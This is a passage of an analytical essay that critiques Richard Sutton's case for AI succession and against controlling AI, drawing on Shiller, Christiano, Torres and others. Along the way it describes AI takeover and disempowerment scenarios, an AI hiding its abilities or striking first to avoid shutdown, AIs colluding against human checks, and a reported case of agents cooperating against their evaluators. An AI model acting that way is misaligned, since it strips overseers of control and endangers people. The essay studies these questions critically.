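The best-known name for the idea that AIs are humanity's offspring comes from Hans Moravec's 1988 book *Mind Children*. Moravec, a roboticist at Carnegie Mellon University, expected machines to become as complex as people within a century and then far surpass them. He hoped people would be proud of these descendants. He reasoned that humans already pass on much of what matters through culture instead of genes, and that machines could carry on the culture without human bodies. He also imagined that people might join their descendants by having a robot surgeon copy their living brains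 into a computer, layer by layer. Thelot (2026), in *The AI Apocalypse*, counts him among the futurists behind the dream that technology can free the mind from the body.

In the passage that Sutton seems to have quoted in 2023, Moravec calls the machines our progeny. This makes his later talk of bowing out less bleak than it sounds, because stepping aside for them resembles what parents do for grown children. Sutton makes a weaker claim. He told Patel that people can choose to see AIs as offspring and celebrate their achievements, or to see them as something else and be horrified.

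One philosophical argument supports choosing the first. In *Why we should create artificial offspring*, Danaher argues that creating them could give human lives more meaning, partly because human-like lives would then continue after present people die. Someone who spends a career on a cure or a cathedral usually hopes that others will be around to benefit. But human children already fulfill that hope. Artificial offspring would add most if humanity were dying out anyway, and they would have to be human-like enough to care about what people had left them.

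Patel replied to Sutton that the Nazis were human too, and that people would worry about handing power to the next generation if they knew it would be Nazis. Sutton did not dispute this. He answered that most people have little influence over what happens anyway. That may be true, but it has no bearing on what the successors would do with their power.

Parents have some grounds for trusting their children, who inherit human emotions and spend years among people who teach them how to behave. An AI gets only what its designers and its training give it. In a 2018 essay, the alignment researcher Paul Christiano wrote that it was just as accurate to compare AIs to the corporations people create as to the children they raise. He imagined an automated PepsiCo spreading through the universe and maximising something like profit.

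Sigal Samuel's *The people who actually want AI to replace humanity* (Vox, 2026) quotes a researcher at a major AI company who said he could accept human extinction because the human spirit would in some sense live on in AIs trained on human text. Sutton cannot easily use this defence, because his agents, which would learn mainly from their own experience, would inherit less from humanity than today's chatbots do.

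Treating AIs as family might still be a real choice, as adoption is. Adoptive parents take on serious duties, but adopting a child doesn't make the child kind, and it doesn't usually oblige the parents to give up the home they live in. So even people who choose to see AIs as their children could want to know how the AIs will behave, and could refuse to give up their own place to them.

### Humanity's record

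Sutton told Patel that humanity may be the best thing there has been but "has not had a super good track record". He thinks people who are happy with the present will be suspicious of change, and says he is open to it because he considers the present pretty bad.

Patel's comparison with Russia under the tsar is a direct reply to this reason, because a bad government does not make every revolution an improvement. Humanity's failings reduce how likely a succession must be to turn out well before it is the better bet, but they are not evidence that any particular successor is that likely to be good. Suppose continued human rule is worth 40 on some scale, a good succession 100, and a bad one 0. Succession is then the better bet only if it has more than a 40 percent chance of being good. Someone who rates human rule at 20 needs only a chance above 20 percent. If a bad succession could be as terrible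 as a good one is wonderful, and so worth −100, the person who rates human rule at 40 would need a chance above 70 percent.

Humanity's poor record may be evidence against welcoming succession, since humans would build the successors amid the same rivalries and with the same carelessness that Sutton complains about. That record is also more mixed than his remark suggests. Even Klotz, who is critical of humanity, mentions that people have eradicated smallpox and raised average lifespans from roughly 30 years to over 70.

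Stewart (2024), in *The human biological advantage over AI*, describes this argument's appeal as a lure, the thought that life is hard and the world unjust, that AI could hardly do worse, and that it would be a relief to give up the work of putting things right. He thinks people who give in to it are abandoning a responsibility. His objection is partly fair, because someone who has managed something badly can also try to manage it better. It would not persuade someone who had good evidence that AI would do much better, but Sutton does not claim to have any.

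### Entitlement and control

Sutton says it is entitled to feel that we should always have things our way because "we are here first." He asked Patel how much control one species on one planet should have over the future.

Sutton has a point about distant galaxies in a million years, but most people who object to succession want something more modest, such as to go on living, raise their children and have a say in the laws they live under. They can resist being displaced without claiming a right to control everything. The families and local goals that Sutton recommends would also be at risk if the most powerful beings in the world wanted to use the land for something else.

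Sutton's complaint that it is aggressive to insist on one future also applies to the builders. A company that creates humanity's successors would push everyone toward one future, including people who wanted no part in it. Whether the company intended to control the outcome would make little difference to those people.

The philosopher Joe Carlsmith takes Sutton's worry seriously but shares few of his hopes. In his essay series *Otherness and control in the age of AGI*, he describes "deep atheism", a fundamental mistrust of nature and of bare intelligence. A deep atheist does not expect the universe to look after anyone, or greater intelligence to bring better values. Carlsmith's main example is Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early and prominent writer on the dangers of AI. Carlsmith sympathises with much of Yudkowsky's view but fears that such deep mistrust can lead people to want extreme control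 over everything that comes after them.

As an alternative, Carlsmith explores gentleness towards animals, aliens and AIs. He cites Timothy Treadwell, the subject of Werner Herzog's film *Grizzly Man*, as a warning. Treadwell tried to live gently among bears until one ate him. His story shows that a person can respect another creature and still be badly wrong about what it will do. Carlsmith told a Stanford class in 2024 that the series is more of a meditation than a single thesis. It offers no simple verdict on succession, but it does suggest that people can give up the wish to control the whole future without trusting whatever replaces them.

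### Whether succession could be voluntary

People could lose their place without agreeing to it. Sutton urged in his conversation with Patel that change be voluntary, which he called "a very important point", but this is hard to reconcile with his claim that succession is inevitable. The extent of the conflict depends on whose agreement he means.

Individuals could be free to refuse a brain implant or a digital afterlife even if succession were certain. Sutton's remarks in Beijing suggest he has this kind of freedom in mind. That freedom offers limited protection, because people who declined enhancement would still live in a world run by others. Similarly, a farmer can refuse a job in the new factory, but she can't keep the valley as it was, and the factory's owners may soon set the rules for everyone.

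Succession cannot both be inevitable and require the agreement of humanity as a whole, because humanity could refuse. Sutton can consistently predict succession and hope that people will consent to it. But someone who considers consent very important should object to any succession that happens without it, and the fourth step of Sutton's argument, in which power flows to the most intelligent, does not require anyone's consent.

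In *In Defense of Artificial Replacement*, the philosopher Derek Shiller tries to describe how humanity could go extinct without violating anyone's wishes. He rules out force and suicide. People would have fewer children, or none, and raise artificial ones instead, until the last humans died in comfort, accompanied by their artificial children. He also says nobody should stop people from having natural children.

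That last condition makes extinction unlikely. Suppose 99 percent of people stop having children, but the remaining 1 percent, about 80 million, keep having them and double in number every 50 years. They would be back to 8 billion in a little over 330 years. Voluntary extinction would require nearly everyone to agree, and their descendants to keep agreeing for generations. A strictly voluntary succession would probably leave a large human population, and the successors would have to let it keep enough land to live on.

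It would also take time, which people may not have. In *Crunch time is now more than ever*, the statistician Olle Häggström (2026) thinks humanity is in very deep trouble unless it pulls "the emergency brakes" almost immediately. He bases this on a November 2026 report by the evaluation group METR about how much AI is speeding up research at Anthropic. He takes it to suggest that AIs able to build their own successors are much closer than people had believed. If he is right, AI could overtake people within a few years, which would be too fast for a gradual change of generations.

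People building advanced AI do not always want the future they expect. In *Handing over humanity*, Teslo (2026) describes a conversation with someone at a big AI laboratory who expects a benevolent AI to rule over people permanently. He told her that he would prefer a different outcome, but that nobody could stop superintelligence now and he saw no other option once it arrived. This is one anonymous man's opinion, but it illustrates how people can accept an outcome because they believe it is inevitable, rather than because they consent to it.

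### Whether a successor's life would be worth living

Anyone deciding whether to welcome the machines has to consider whether they would be conscious, a question Chalmers could leave out of his forecast. If the successors had no experiences, nothing they did would be good or bad for them, even if their activity might fill the galaxy. Sutton does not mention consciousness in his reasons for welcoming succession, and the definition of intelligence he takes from McCarthy could fit a system that feels nothing.

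Shiller supplies much of what Sutton leaves out. Shiller assumes that people will be able to give artificial minds any morally important trait that natural minds have, including consciousness, love and joy, and that designers could fairly easily omit human defects such as ageing, cruelty and prejudice. He thinks that once people can make creatures that live significantly better lives than humans and use resources more efficiently, the decent thing would be for humanity to arrange its own extinction to make room for them.

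He reaches this conclusion from a principle many people accept, that it is wrong to gain a little now by greatly harming future generations. Most people would condemn a society that wrecked the climate for its own profit. Yet such a large decision also changes who meets whom, and therefore which children are born. The people living in the hotter world would never have existed if their ancestors had acted differently, so as long as their lives are worth living, it is hard to say that the decision made them worse off.

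If wrecking the climate is still wrong, it must be because it leads to a world whose inhabitants fare worse than those of the alternative. But then it should count in an action's favour that it leads to a world whose inhabitants fare much better, at least when present people sacrifice little. Shiller calls this the Future Beneficence Principle. Artificial creatures would be future inhabitants like any others, and the land, energy and effort that support one human might support several of them, or happier ones.

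Shiller considers the suggestion that people should improve themselves instead. He replies that building a good life from scratch is probably easier than repairing bodies that evolved for survival, and that even perfect humans would need a lot of farmland. He also addresses the worry that the world would lose some of its variety, answering that artificial creatures could differ from each other more than people do, and that a few small human communities could remain for diversity. This last reply concedes a lot, because humanity would not be extinct if those communities remained.

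Shiller admits that a reader who can't accept the conclusion may take it as a reason to reject one of the assumptions. The assumption about design matters most for Sutton. Shiller's creatures are deeply caring and wise because their makers chose those traits and managed to build them in. Sutton distrusts the idea that people should settle the goals of future minds, and his agents would form much of their character through experience. Shiller's argument therefore supports succession only if people have a degree of control over their successors that Sutton does not ask for and might well oppose.

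Whether machines could be conscious is still an open question. Shiller notes that engineers are getting better at using artificial parts to reproduce what neurons do. If they eventually built a whole creature that behaved as people do, he thinks there would be strong pressure to believe that it also felt as people do. Still, he considers it very reasonable to doubt that anyone could ever know whether it did.

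Stewart denies that it is possible. He argues that pain, fear and love depend on a central nervous system, which nobody can manufacture or simulate, and that only beings who have felt suffering can understand why it is wrong to cause it. His vivid descriptions of what fear and love do to a human body show how humans feel things, but they don't rule out other ways of feeling them. He also compares AI to psychopaths, who can imitate empathy without having it. The comparison rather weakens his case, since psychopaths have central nervous systems too, so feeling pain is evidently not enough to make somebody care about the pain of others.

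### Whether a successor would do good

Christiano argues that even if an AI deserves kindness because it can suffer, it does not follow that anyone should be happy with whatever it chooses to do. A conscious AI might have a wonderful life and still do terrible things with its power. He worries that compassionate people will confuse whether an AI deserves kindness with whether its choices are good, and that developers will soon be able to build AIs optimised to win sympathy. People might then hand the universe to an automated corporation because it seemed so human, and anyone who objected would look like a monster.

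Christiano is an unusual critic because he thinks some AIs would be good successors even if nobody had aligned them with human wishes. In his example, people simulate a planet like Earth until evolution produces a civilisation there, then show its members the real world and hand over control to them. Although alien, they would have a history much like humanity's, and he finds it plausible that they would do about as much good with the universe as people would.

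Christiano counts an AI as a good successor only if he would rather give it control of the world than accept a gamble with a 90 percent chance of an aligned AI and a 10 percent chance of extinction. If an aligned AI is worth 100 and extinction is worth 0, the gamble is worth 90, so a good successor must be worth more than 90. He guessed that an unaligned AI's own flourishing might recover 25 percent of the value lost by building it, which comes to about 25 on the same scale. He was very unsure of this guess and thought that further reflection might move it to zero or above 90 percent. *Thinking about morally valuable unaligned AI*, a later essay, takes up the same possibility. Christiano would still much rather build an aligned AI first, because people could then think for longer before making any permanent decision.

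*Analyzing the moral value of unaligned AIs* suggests that low estimates like this often come from a stereotype. People picture a paperclip maximiser, an imaginary AI that turns everything it can reach into paperclips, or they assume that an AI's preferences will be random and alien unless somebody makes an extraordinary effort to prevent it. The essay's evidence includes a Twitter poll, which can show what some people had in mind but not whether they were wrong. The criticism is partly fair to anyone who treats the paperclip maximiser as the typical case, since a system trained on human writing may well pick up some human concerns. An agent that learned from its own rewards would have fewer chances to do so, which makes this defence weaker for the successors Sutton has in mind than for successors trained on human writing, which he doesn't expect.

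### Faggella's worthy successor

Dan Faggella, an AI market researcher, wants humanity to have what he calls a worthy successor. In September 2025 he held an invitation-only symposium on the idea at the New York Academy of Sciences, with staff from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and xAI in the audience. Samuel, who attended for Vox, describes a worthy successor as an AI so far beyond people that they would want it to replace them. Faggella compared consciousness, with its capacity for experience and moral value, to a flame that humanity carries like a torch. He suggested that if AI could carry the flame much further and produce forms of bliss that people can't imagine, they should let it.

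According to Shapiro, Faggella also speaks of "potentia", apparently something like the spark of life, and thinks people have a moral duty to create a superior species and then step aside. He asks more than Sutton does of both people and the AI. By his standard, an AI that felt nothing would be a disaster, because that spark would be lost.

In his interview with Patel, Sutton set no such test for telling a good succession from a bad one. He might ask whether everyone could agree on Faggella's standard, as he did about Patel's. People would disagree about what makes a successor worthy, but they can still agree that some successors are unacceptable. Someone who welcomes succession without any test has no grounds for rejecting even those.

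Faggella's image does not quite support his conclusion, since one torch can light another without going out. To show that humans should make way for AIs, he would need something like Shiller's claim that humans use up resources that better minds could use better. But if the universe is as large and empty as it appears, AIs that wanted to spread consciousness would have plenty of room elsewhere.

### The humanist objection

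Samuel argues in Vox that value is always value to someone, "and we're valuable to us". She objects that successionists talk about value as if it didn't depend on anyone. When somebody says a more valuable species should replace humanity, she asks to whom it would be more valuable.

This is a good answer to Sutton's appeal to the point of view of the universe, because a universe has no preferences. It is less decisive against Shiller. If the successors were conscious, their lives would matter to them too, and Samuel would have to defend preferring humans to other beings with as much to lose. Shiller regards that preference as a bias, like favouring one's own race or sex. Google's co-founder Larry Page made a similar accusation in 2015, when he called Elon Musk a speciesist for not wanting digital minds to take over.

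But not every preference of this sort is a prejudice. A mother can feed her own child first without claiming that the child is objectively more important than others, and few people would tell her to exchange her child for a happier one. Humans could likewise treat AIs fairly, and avoid harming them, without agreeing to be replaced by them. The comparison with racism is much stronger against someone who wants to mistreat existing AIs than against someone who only declines to create the beings that would displace her.

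Samuel wants a new humanism that can help people decide which changes to accept, rather than one that keeps humanity exactly as it is. She points out that people have always changed themselves. Farmed food reshaped their jaws, for example, and algorithms are now reshaping their attention. She therefore thinks it is not enough to say, as Pope Leo does in a recent encyclical, that people must "remain profoundly human". The philosopher Shannon Vallor, whom she quotes, calls the older humanism naive. In *The Danger Of Superhuman AI Is Not What You Think*, Vallor (2024) had already objected that talk of "superhuman" AI quietly erases what is most important about being human. This objection applies fairly directly to Sutton, because he ranks beings by intelligence and hardly mentions anything else that people value in each other.

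Both sides also try to explain why their opponents believe what they do. *The Memetics of AI Successionism* argues that people find the risks of AI painful to think about, so ideas that relieve the pain will spread, especially ones that make humanity's replacement seem desirable, heroic or inevitable. Sutton presents it as all three. Vox has also traced successionism to old religious ideas about salvation. Shiller thinks people resist his conclusion because creatures are naturally attached to their own existence. Any of these explanations may be correct, but people can hold a true belief for a bad reason, so the arguments have to be judged separately.

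### What the label covers

Calling Sutton, Faggella and Page "successionists" is convenient but can mislead. Futurism's *Apocalypse Now, Hopefully* puts Sutton among the "cheerful apocalyptics", the author David A. Price's name for people in technology who would let advanced artificial life loose and accept being surpassed. The name describes Sutton's mood better than his forecast, which also includes humans who enhance themselves.

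The philosopher Émile Torres (2026) argues in *"AI Successionism" Is Dangerously Misleading* that the label hides a larger group. Torres criticizes both Samuel and Häggström for using it, Häggström in a 2026 essay on those who welcome the end. On Torres's account, AI successionists want autonomous machines, built from scratch, to displace humanity like an invasive species on an island. Torres says many others in Silicon Valley reject that but still want posthumans to replace the biological species. They hope to become the posthumans themselves by enhancing their bodies or uploading their minds. Torres calls both groups pro-extinctionist and expects them to argue in public about which kind of extinction is best.

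The distinction helps us understand Sutton, who belongs partly to each group. It also explains an awkward moment described in *Digital Eugenics and the Extinction of Humanity* (Torres, 2025). When the columnist Ross Douthat asked the investor Peter Thiel whether he would prefer the human race to endure, Thiel hesitated, said the question contained many others, and finally answered that it should survive. He then said he wanted people to be able to change their hearts, minds and whole bodies, and whether humanity would survive such changes depends on what counts as humanity.

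Torres's broader accusation is harder to accept. Some people want posthumans to exist alongside ordinary humans, and Torres thinks this could not last, because posthumans would have no use for people who took up space and resources. That assumes the powerful keep others alive only when they are useful, which is not always so. Adults look after their pets and their retired parents, as Byrnes points out, although his example offers hope only if the posthumans care about people. Torres also lists Sam Altman of OpenAI and Dario Amodei of Anthropic as pro-extinctionists, because they are interested in merging with machines or radically changing human biology. Torres is inferring where their hopes would lead, and concedes that Amodei would probably never say in public that the species should die out.

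Elon Musk, whom Page once accused of favouring his own species, has since moved closer to Page's view. In October 2026 he wrote that spreading superintelligence to the stars would be "a great success condition for a biological bootloader". A bootloader is the small program that starts a computer and then hands over to the main system. Torres (2026) writes in *Would the Singularity Foment War?* that many readers thought Musk meant that machines should replace humanity. Torres discusses both replacement and disempowerment, in which people might survive but would no longer be in charge.

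Williams (2026), in *Dario Amodei disavowed AI handoverism. I don't believe him*, uses a newer term, handoverism, for a different view, the belief that humanity should give control to some all-powerful AI. He says that the public strongly dislikes the idea, but cites an estimate by Teslo that 30 to 40 percent of people working on AI safety support it. Amodei has denied that he or Anthropic supports it, and Williams argues that Amodei's writings suggest otherwise. Sutton would probably reject this kind of handover because he dislikes central authority.

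## Sutton's case against controlling AI, and the objection from unequal power

Sutton's dislike of central authority also explains much of his opposition to controlling AI. He thinks people have faced the same question in deciding how far to control each other. In the abstract of his Los Angeles lecture, Sutton writes that "the politics of AI parallels the politics of people", and that in both cases people should avoid central control based on fear and seek decentralised cooperation, in which agents with different goals deal with each other because each benefits, and no central authority directs them. The agents can be people or machines, according to BetaKit's *Richard Sutton warns against “centralized control” of AI regulation based on fear*, which covers a speech he gave in May 2025.

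### Trade between people who want different things

Two people can cooperate without wanting the same thing. A baker wants money for her rent and her customer wants breakfast, so both gain when he buys a loaf. According to Xinmin Evening News (2025), Sutton said in his Shanghai speech of September 2025 that economies work best when people have different goals and abilities, and that agents with different goals can benefit each other in the same way. He admitted that cooperation is not always possible, but he called it the source of everything good in the world and urged people to build institutions that support it.

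Those institutions include governments. According to Huanqiu's *外滩大会* (2025), a Chinese report of the same speech, Sutton said that markets and governments both help people cooperate and punish those who do harm. So he does not oppose all rules, but he objects to forcing human goals on AIs, which he attributed to "us versus them" distrust, and to central limits on AI development, which he thinks may hold back innovation and social progress.

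Sutton had already compared AIs with people in March 2023. Kennedy-Glans (2023), in *Edmonton AI guru Rich Sutton has lost his DeepMind but not his ambition*, quotes him asking whether AIs should be free or tightly controlled, then asking the same about people. "It's the same thing," he said. According to Rifat, he added in Toronto later that year that the goals of AIs and people need not match perfectly, since people with different values manage to live together. He also thought it arrogant to presume that human goals are the best.

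The point about economies is sound, but people who trade with each other usually have a good deal in common. A baker and her customer both want to stay alive and out of prison, and they agree on what it means to owe somebody money. Shared goals can also make cooperation easier. Sutton told Sequoia Capital that he wants the small team at Oak Lab to be "super aligned" so that they can work together productively. Bayesian Investor's blog post *Cooperation with and between AGI's* (2022) gives the example of companies that pay their employees partly in shares. The shares bring employees closer to a single goal, profit, and if anything managers then plan less of the work centrally, because they trust employees more. Someone can therefore share Sutton's dislike of central control and still want AIs to have much the same goals as people.

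Choosing an AI's goals also differs from controlling a person. A government that censors a novelist stops her from doing something she already wanted to do. An AI wants nothing until somebody builds and trains it, so the people who choose its first goals are not overruling it. They can't avoid the choice either, because leaving the goals to chance is also a decision. Even Sutton's experiential agents would start with a reward that a person had chosen. The comparison with censorship fits better once an AI has its own goals and people try to stop it from acting on them.

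### Tariffs, fear and who would be in charge

In his May 2025 speech in Edmonton, Sutton cited calls to pause AI development, impose safety requirements and restrict computing power as examples of central control. He said fear drives these calls and compared them to efforts to control people, such as speech restrictions and tariffs, according to *Sutton warns of risk of ‘centralized control of AI’* (Hemmadi, 2025).

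All three measures would mainly restrict the people and companies that build AI. A tariff or a speech restriction interferes with two parties who both want to trade or talk, and often leaves both worse off. Safety requirements usually protect people who never agreed to the deal, such as those living under the flight path of a badly built aircraft. Free countries regulate aircraft, medicines and dams for this reason without becoming tyrannies. Whether AI is more like aircraft or newspapers depends on how dangerous it is. Sutton thinks people exaggerate the danger, but his comparison with tariffs is not evidence that they do.

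He explained himself more fully in September 2025 at the Heidelberg Laureate Forum, a gathering in Germany of prize-winning mathematicians and computer scientists. BTA's *2024 Turing Award Winner Sutton* (2025), a report from the Bulgarian news agency, reports that he strongly opposed a proposal for a United Nations framework on artificial general intelligence. He wanted "permissionless innovation", in which people can try new things without first asking an authority. He thought the field was far too new to regulate, and said he did not know how anyone could regulate something genuinely intelligent. He also asked who would be in control if people decided that somebody should be, and answered that it would be some government, and perhaps Donald Trump.

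This worry is serious, because anyone who could decide what every AI may want or do would have enormous power and could use it against critics and rivals as easily as against dangerous machines. But it applies much more to a single world authority than to ordinary safety laws, which countries can pass separately and courts can strike down. Waiting is also risky, because if nobody regulates AI until it is genuinely intelligent, it may already be able to resist the first rules.

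Sutton also told BTA that people fear being controlled and so grasp at "a control that we have never really had". Fear can cause the conflict people are afraid of. Foresight Institute's *4. SKIM THE MANUAL*, a chapter from a technology non-profit's book about voluntary cooperation, calls this a Hobbesian trap. Alice plans something that would make her much better off and Bob somewhat worse off. Bob foresees this and may strike first. Alice expects him to, so she has a reason to weaken him before he can. Both would do better by cooperating, but neither trusts the other enough.

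People and AIs could fall into the same trap. If people planned to shut down every AI that became capable enough to worry them, an AI that wanted to keep running would have a reason to hide its abilities or act first. However, two sides that fear each other usually can't relax until they can check what the other is doing, and people can't yet reliably check an AI's intentions. A safety requirement that let outsiders test AI systems could therefore help build the trust Sutton wants.

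### Slaves, citizens and self-driving cars

Sutton argues that controlling powerful AIs would make them slaves, an objection that concerns the AIs' own interests. In his Toronto talk, according to Rifat, he imagined some AIs living among people like citizens and cooperating with them despite having different goals. He saw no need to assume that letting AIs set their own goals would be catastrophic, and he asked other researchers to consider the idea instead of dismissing it.

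Slavery is wrong mainly because of what it does to the enslaved, who suffer and want to be free. So the charge of slavery depends on whether an AI can suffer or mind being controlled. Some people would also object to building a conscious mind that was happy to serve, much as they would object to parents who raised a child to be a contented servant. That is a reason not to build such a mind, but it would not oblige people who had built one to give it power.

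Sutton exempted systems such as self-driving cars, but Rifat's summary of the session gives no rule for distinguishing them from possible citizens, and a rule that suits Sutton's purpose is hard to find.

Sutton could not use a machine's design to decide whether it qualified for citizenship. He told Sequoia Capital that a machine that learns from experience could be a robot, an assistant on somebody's phone, or a system that routes packets of data through the internet. One machine might therefore drive a car while another with the same design qualifies for citizenship.

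Danger is a more natural reason to control a car, because an uncontrolled car could kill somebody. But a much more capable system could do much more damage, so if danger justifies control, people would have most reason to control the systems that Sutton most wants to free. Consciousness would be a better moral test, since it is hard to see how anyone could wrong a machine that feels nothing, but nobody has a reliable way to detect it.

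Sutton has emphasised public acceptance. BetaKit's *At Upper Bound, AI experts debate what it means to be a person* reports a debate in Alberta in May 2026, in which he said that machines will be persons one day, but "That time is not now." He added that a very important part of machines being people is for the public to get used to it and be able to treat them as true people. Public acceptance matters for legal rights, which offer little protection if nobody respects them, but it is a poor guide to who deserves them. For centuries, many societies refused to treat enslaved people as people, and today a lonely user can become attached to a chatbot whether or not it feels anything.

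If no machine is a person yet, controlling one is not slavery, and Sutton's argument about slavery gives no reason to oppose controls on today's systems. People would still need some way to notice when a machine had become a person.

Citizenship for AIs would also raise practical problems. If every copy of an AI could vote, it might outvote a whole country by copying itself overnight, but copies that had to share one vote would not be citizens on the same terms as people. The AI ethicist Katrina Ingram, who took part in the Alberta debate, argued that ownership would have to "go out the window" if humanity was to avoid digital slavery. A company trying to build such minds, as Oak Lab is, would then lose the right to own its product if it succeeded.

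Human citizens also live under many controls. They need a licence to drive a car or practise medicine, and they can go to prison for hurting people. An AI citizen on the same terms would have to meet some safety requirements from the start.

### Cooperation between unequal parties

Treating AIs as free citizens would not guarantee that they would treat people well in return. People cooperate partly because no individual is much stronger than everybody else. Thomas Hobbes observed in 1651 that even the weakest person is strong enough to kill the strongest, by trickery or with the help of others. People also depend on each other for food, work and company, and they share courts and police that few can defy alone. An AI far more capable than people might have little to fear from them and little need of them, and might be able to ignore or take over their institutions.

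David Hume considered a similar case in 1751. He imagined rational creatures living among humans but so much weaker in body and mind that they could never resist or make anyone feel their resentment. He thought people ought to treat them gently, but that the rules of justice and property would not apply to them, because society requires some degree of equality. People might be in the position of Hume's creatures among superintelligent AIs.

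A small calculation makes the objection more exact. Suppose a stronger party can either trade with a weaker one or attack it and take what it has, and suppose it cares only about its own gain. It does better by cooperating when:

g > p·s − c

Here g is what the stronger party gains from trade, s is the value of what it could seize, p is its chance of winning, and c is what it would lose by fighting. The right-hand side is its expected net gain from attacking.

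Let s be 100 and g be 20. If the parties are roughly equal, the stronger one has about an even chance of winning and the fight will be expensive, so let p be 0.5 and c be 60. The expected profit from attacking is 0.5 × 100 − 60 = −10, and trade is clearly better. If one party is far stronger, with p at 0.99 and c at only 5, the expected profit is 0.99 × 100 − 5 = 94. That is nearly five times what it would gain from trade, so it attacks. The numbers are invented, but changing one at a time shows what matters:

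| Situation | p | c | Expected profit from attacking | Better choice if trade brings 20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rough equals, expensive conflict | 0.5 | 60 | −10 | Trade |
| Rough equals, cheap conflict | 0.5 | 5 | 45 | Attack |
| One side far stronger, cheap conflict | 0.99 | 5 | 94 | Attack |
| One side far stronger, expensive conflict | 0.99 | 85 | 14 | Trade |

Equal power is not enough to keep the peace if the parties would lose little by fighting, and a very strong party will still trade if it would lose enough by attacking. Superintelligent AI is a problem because it might both win easily and lose little in the fight.

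Real dealings between unequal groups are more mixed than this. Bayesian Investor points out that cats have been very successful at getting people to feed them, stroke them and often pay for their medical care. But people also agree among themselves to sterilise cats, and cats have no say in it. A kindergarten class could in theory bargain with its teachers for more cookies, but the teachers can draw on a century of other teachers' experience with children, and the children will leave within a year.

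People in a world run by AIs might hope to live as the Amish do now in North America. The Amish, a Christian group that avoids much modern technology, are doing well there, and can negotiate lower medical fees because they can credibly promise not to sue. But their culture did not survive in Europe, and Bayesian Investor calls their situation fairly tenuous. People living under AIs would have the same reason to be nervous.

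The calculation also leaves out affection. A stronger party that cared about the weaker one would count harm to the weaker one as harm to itself, and might never consider attacking, just as few parents consider robbing their children. But if people relied on such affection, their safety would depend on the AI's values, and they would have good reason to shape those values before it became strong. Sutton's comparison with human society was attractive partly because it seemed to make shaping the AI's values unnecessary.

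Sutton seems to accept that cooperation requires some balance of power. He told BTA that the alternative to central control is a world with no dominant forces, and gave the example of nations, none of which dominates all the others. He also compared his ideal society to coral reefs and jungles, where many forces compete and none dominates completely. He said dystopia follows whenever one entity gains dominant control.

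This is hard to reconcile with the last step of his argument for succession, in which power goes to the most intelligent. He could reply that the power would be spread among many AIs, with none of them dominant. But the reef is not a very comforting example, because bigger fish eat many of the small ones even though no species rules it. People could be similarly vulnerable in a world without a dominant AI.

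### What might restrain a stronger party

Anything that increases the losses from conflict helps the weaker side, and law is the most familiar example. With the figures above, trade would become the better choice for a far stronger AI only if it expected a penalty of more than 74, on top of the 5 it would lose by fighting. Courts can impose such a penalty if someone has the force to back them up. AIs that own property and sign contracts with each other might also want to keep the courts, because they need the law to protect both. An AI that watched others rob people might wonder whether it would be next.

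History gives this hope only limited support. Eighteenth-century slave traders used contracts, credit and insurance with each other, while the people they sold had almost no rights. European settlers respected each other's land titles as they took land from the people who already lived there. A legal system can work well for those it protects and exclude others, especially when the two groups are easy to tell apart. Humans and AIs would be easy to tell apart, unless by then many people had merged with machines.

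Even AIs that stuck to voluntary dealings could harm people through side effects. Bayesian Investor gives the example of waste heat. One computer's heat hardly matters, but a large enough population of AIs could warm the Earth enough to restrict biological life. A rule that all interactions must be voluntary does not obviously cover this, and the AIs might say "tough luck", or decide on humans' behalf that humans would be safer as uploaded minds.

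Reputation can also keep a stronger party honest, because an agent that cheats one partner may lose many others. But a bad reputation hurts a cheat only if the victims, or somebody who cares about them, can withhold something the cheat wants. Bayesian Investor expects AIs that can act as general-purpose agents to stop relying on human employers, so the threat of not being hired would mean little to them. Reputation might even work against people. AIs may expect each other to keep very strictly to contracts, and Bayesian Investor asks whether they would become reluctant to deal with a human who had missed a deadline by five seconds.

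A better reason for a strong party to cooperate is that it can trade with a weaker party repeatedly but can take everything from it only once. Suppose the gain of 20 comes every year, and the stronger party values each year's gain at 90 percent of the previous year's. The series is worth 20 / (1 − 0.9) = 200, more than double the 94 from attacking. A less patient party that valued each year's gain at 75 percent of the previous year's would value the series at only 80 and attack. If the gains from trade grew over time, even some impatient parties would have reason to cooperate.

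For this to work, people must continue to have something to offer. A party that is better at everything can still gain from trading with a weaker one, because it can then concentrate on what it does best. But the weaker party also uses land, food and energy, and the stronger one may have a more valuable use for them. Horses could still pull ploughs after the tractor arrived, but farmers stopped keeping most of them. If AI improved and people did not, the gains from trade might shrink. For the more patient party, if the gain fell by a fifth each year, the series would be worth only about 71, and attacking would again be worth more. The AI could also trade while that was worthwhile and attack afterwards.

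People might get more protection from having many AIs, each able to restrain the others. The Foresight Institute's book argues for this view, predicting that a variety of AIs would recreate checks and balances like those in the United States constitution. Javed gave a reason to expect variety when he told Sequoia Capital that the two largest systems in the world could not model each other, because they would be equally complex. So an AI planning an attack could not be sure what its rivals would do, and several might join forces against it.

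However, this would help people only if some of the AIs took their side. Bayesian Investor notes that a better balance of power among humans does little for chimpanzees. The AIs might also settle their differences and act together. They could exchange ideas in richer forms than words, read each other's code, and adopt a shared goal that partly satisfied each AI's own goals. Bayesian Investor thinks AIs at roughly human level are unlikely to cooperate this closely, but does not know how long it would take after that. The American constitution works partly because politicians can collude only to a limited extent, and AIs may be much better at it.

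As precautions, the engineer Eric Drexler has suggested that developers have different AIs criticise each other's answers, give each one only the information its task requires, and use fixed copies that remember nothing from one task to the next. Bayesian Investor sees a 50 percent chance that such ideas will allow enough time to find a more stable solution. These precautions would be harder to apply to Sutton's agents, which never stop learning and so carry their memories from one task to the next.

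In *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, a report that METR published in August, Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) found that about 1,200 AI agents cooperated with each other against their evaluators' intentions, even though their developer had meant to keep them apart. Sutton is right that cooperation does not need a central authority to order it, but people who are counting on AIs to restrain each other can't assume that they will.

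### Whether AI would stay decentralised

Sutton's hopes also depend on control over AI being spread widely, but several features of the technology tend to concentrate it. Only a few rich companies and governments can afford the computing power needed to train the most capable systems. AIs are also easier to control than people in many ways. An owner can retrain an AI, test it in millions of situations, restore it to an earlier state and copy the version that obeys best. Obedient AIs would let dictators and billionaires buy loyal, intelligent labour directly. Without them, a dictator relies on soldiers and officials who may refuse an order, and a billionaire who wants the help of a thousand clever people has to persuade each of them.

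One company or government could therefore dominate the others by getting far enough ahead, even without a pause or safety law, and permissionless innovation would not stop it. But the same possibility supports Sutton's suspicion of perfectly obedient AIs, because they would obey a bad owner too.

Other features of AI favour decentralisation. Running a finished system costs far less than training it, so a skill that one company spent heavily to develop can become cheap for millions of people to use. Training might also become cheap if Sutton and Javed can build the efficient learning systems they have in mind.

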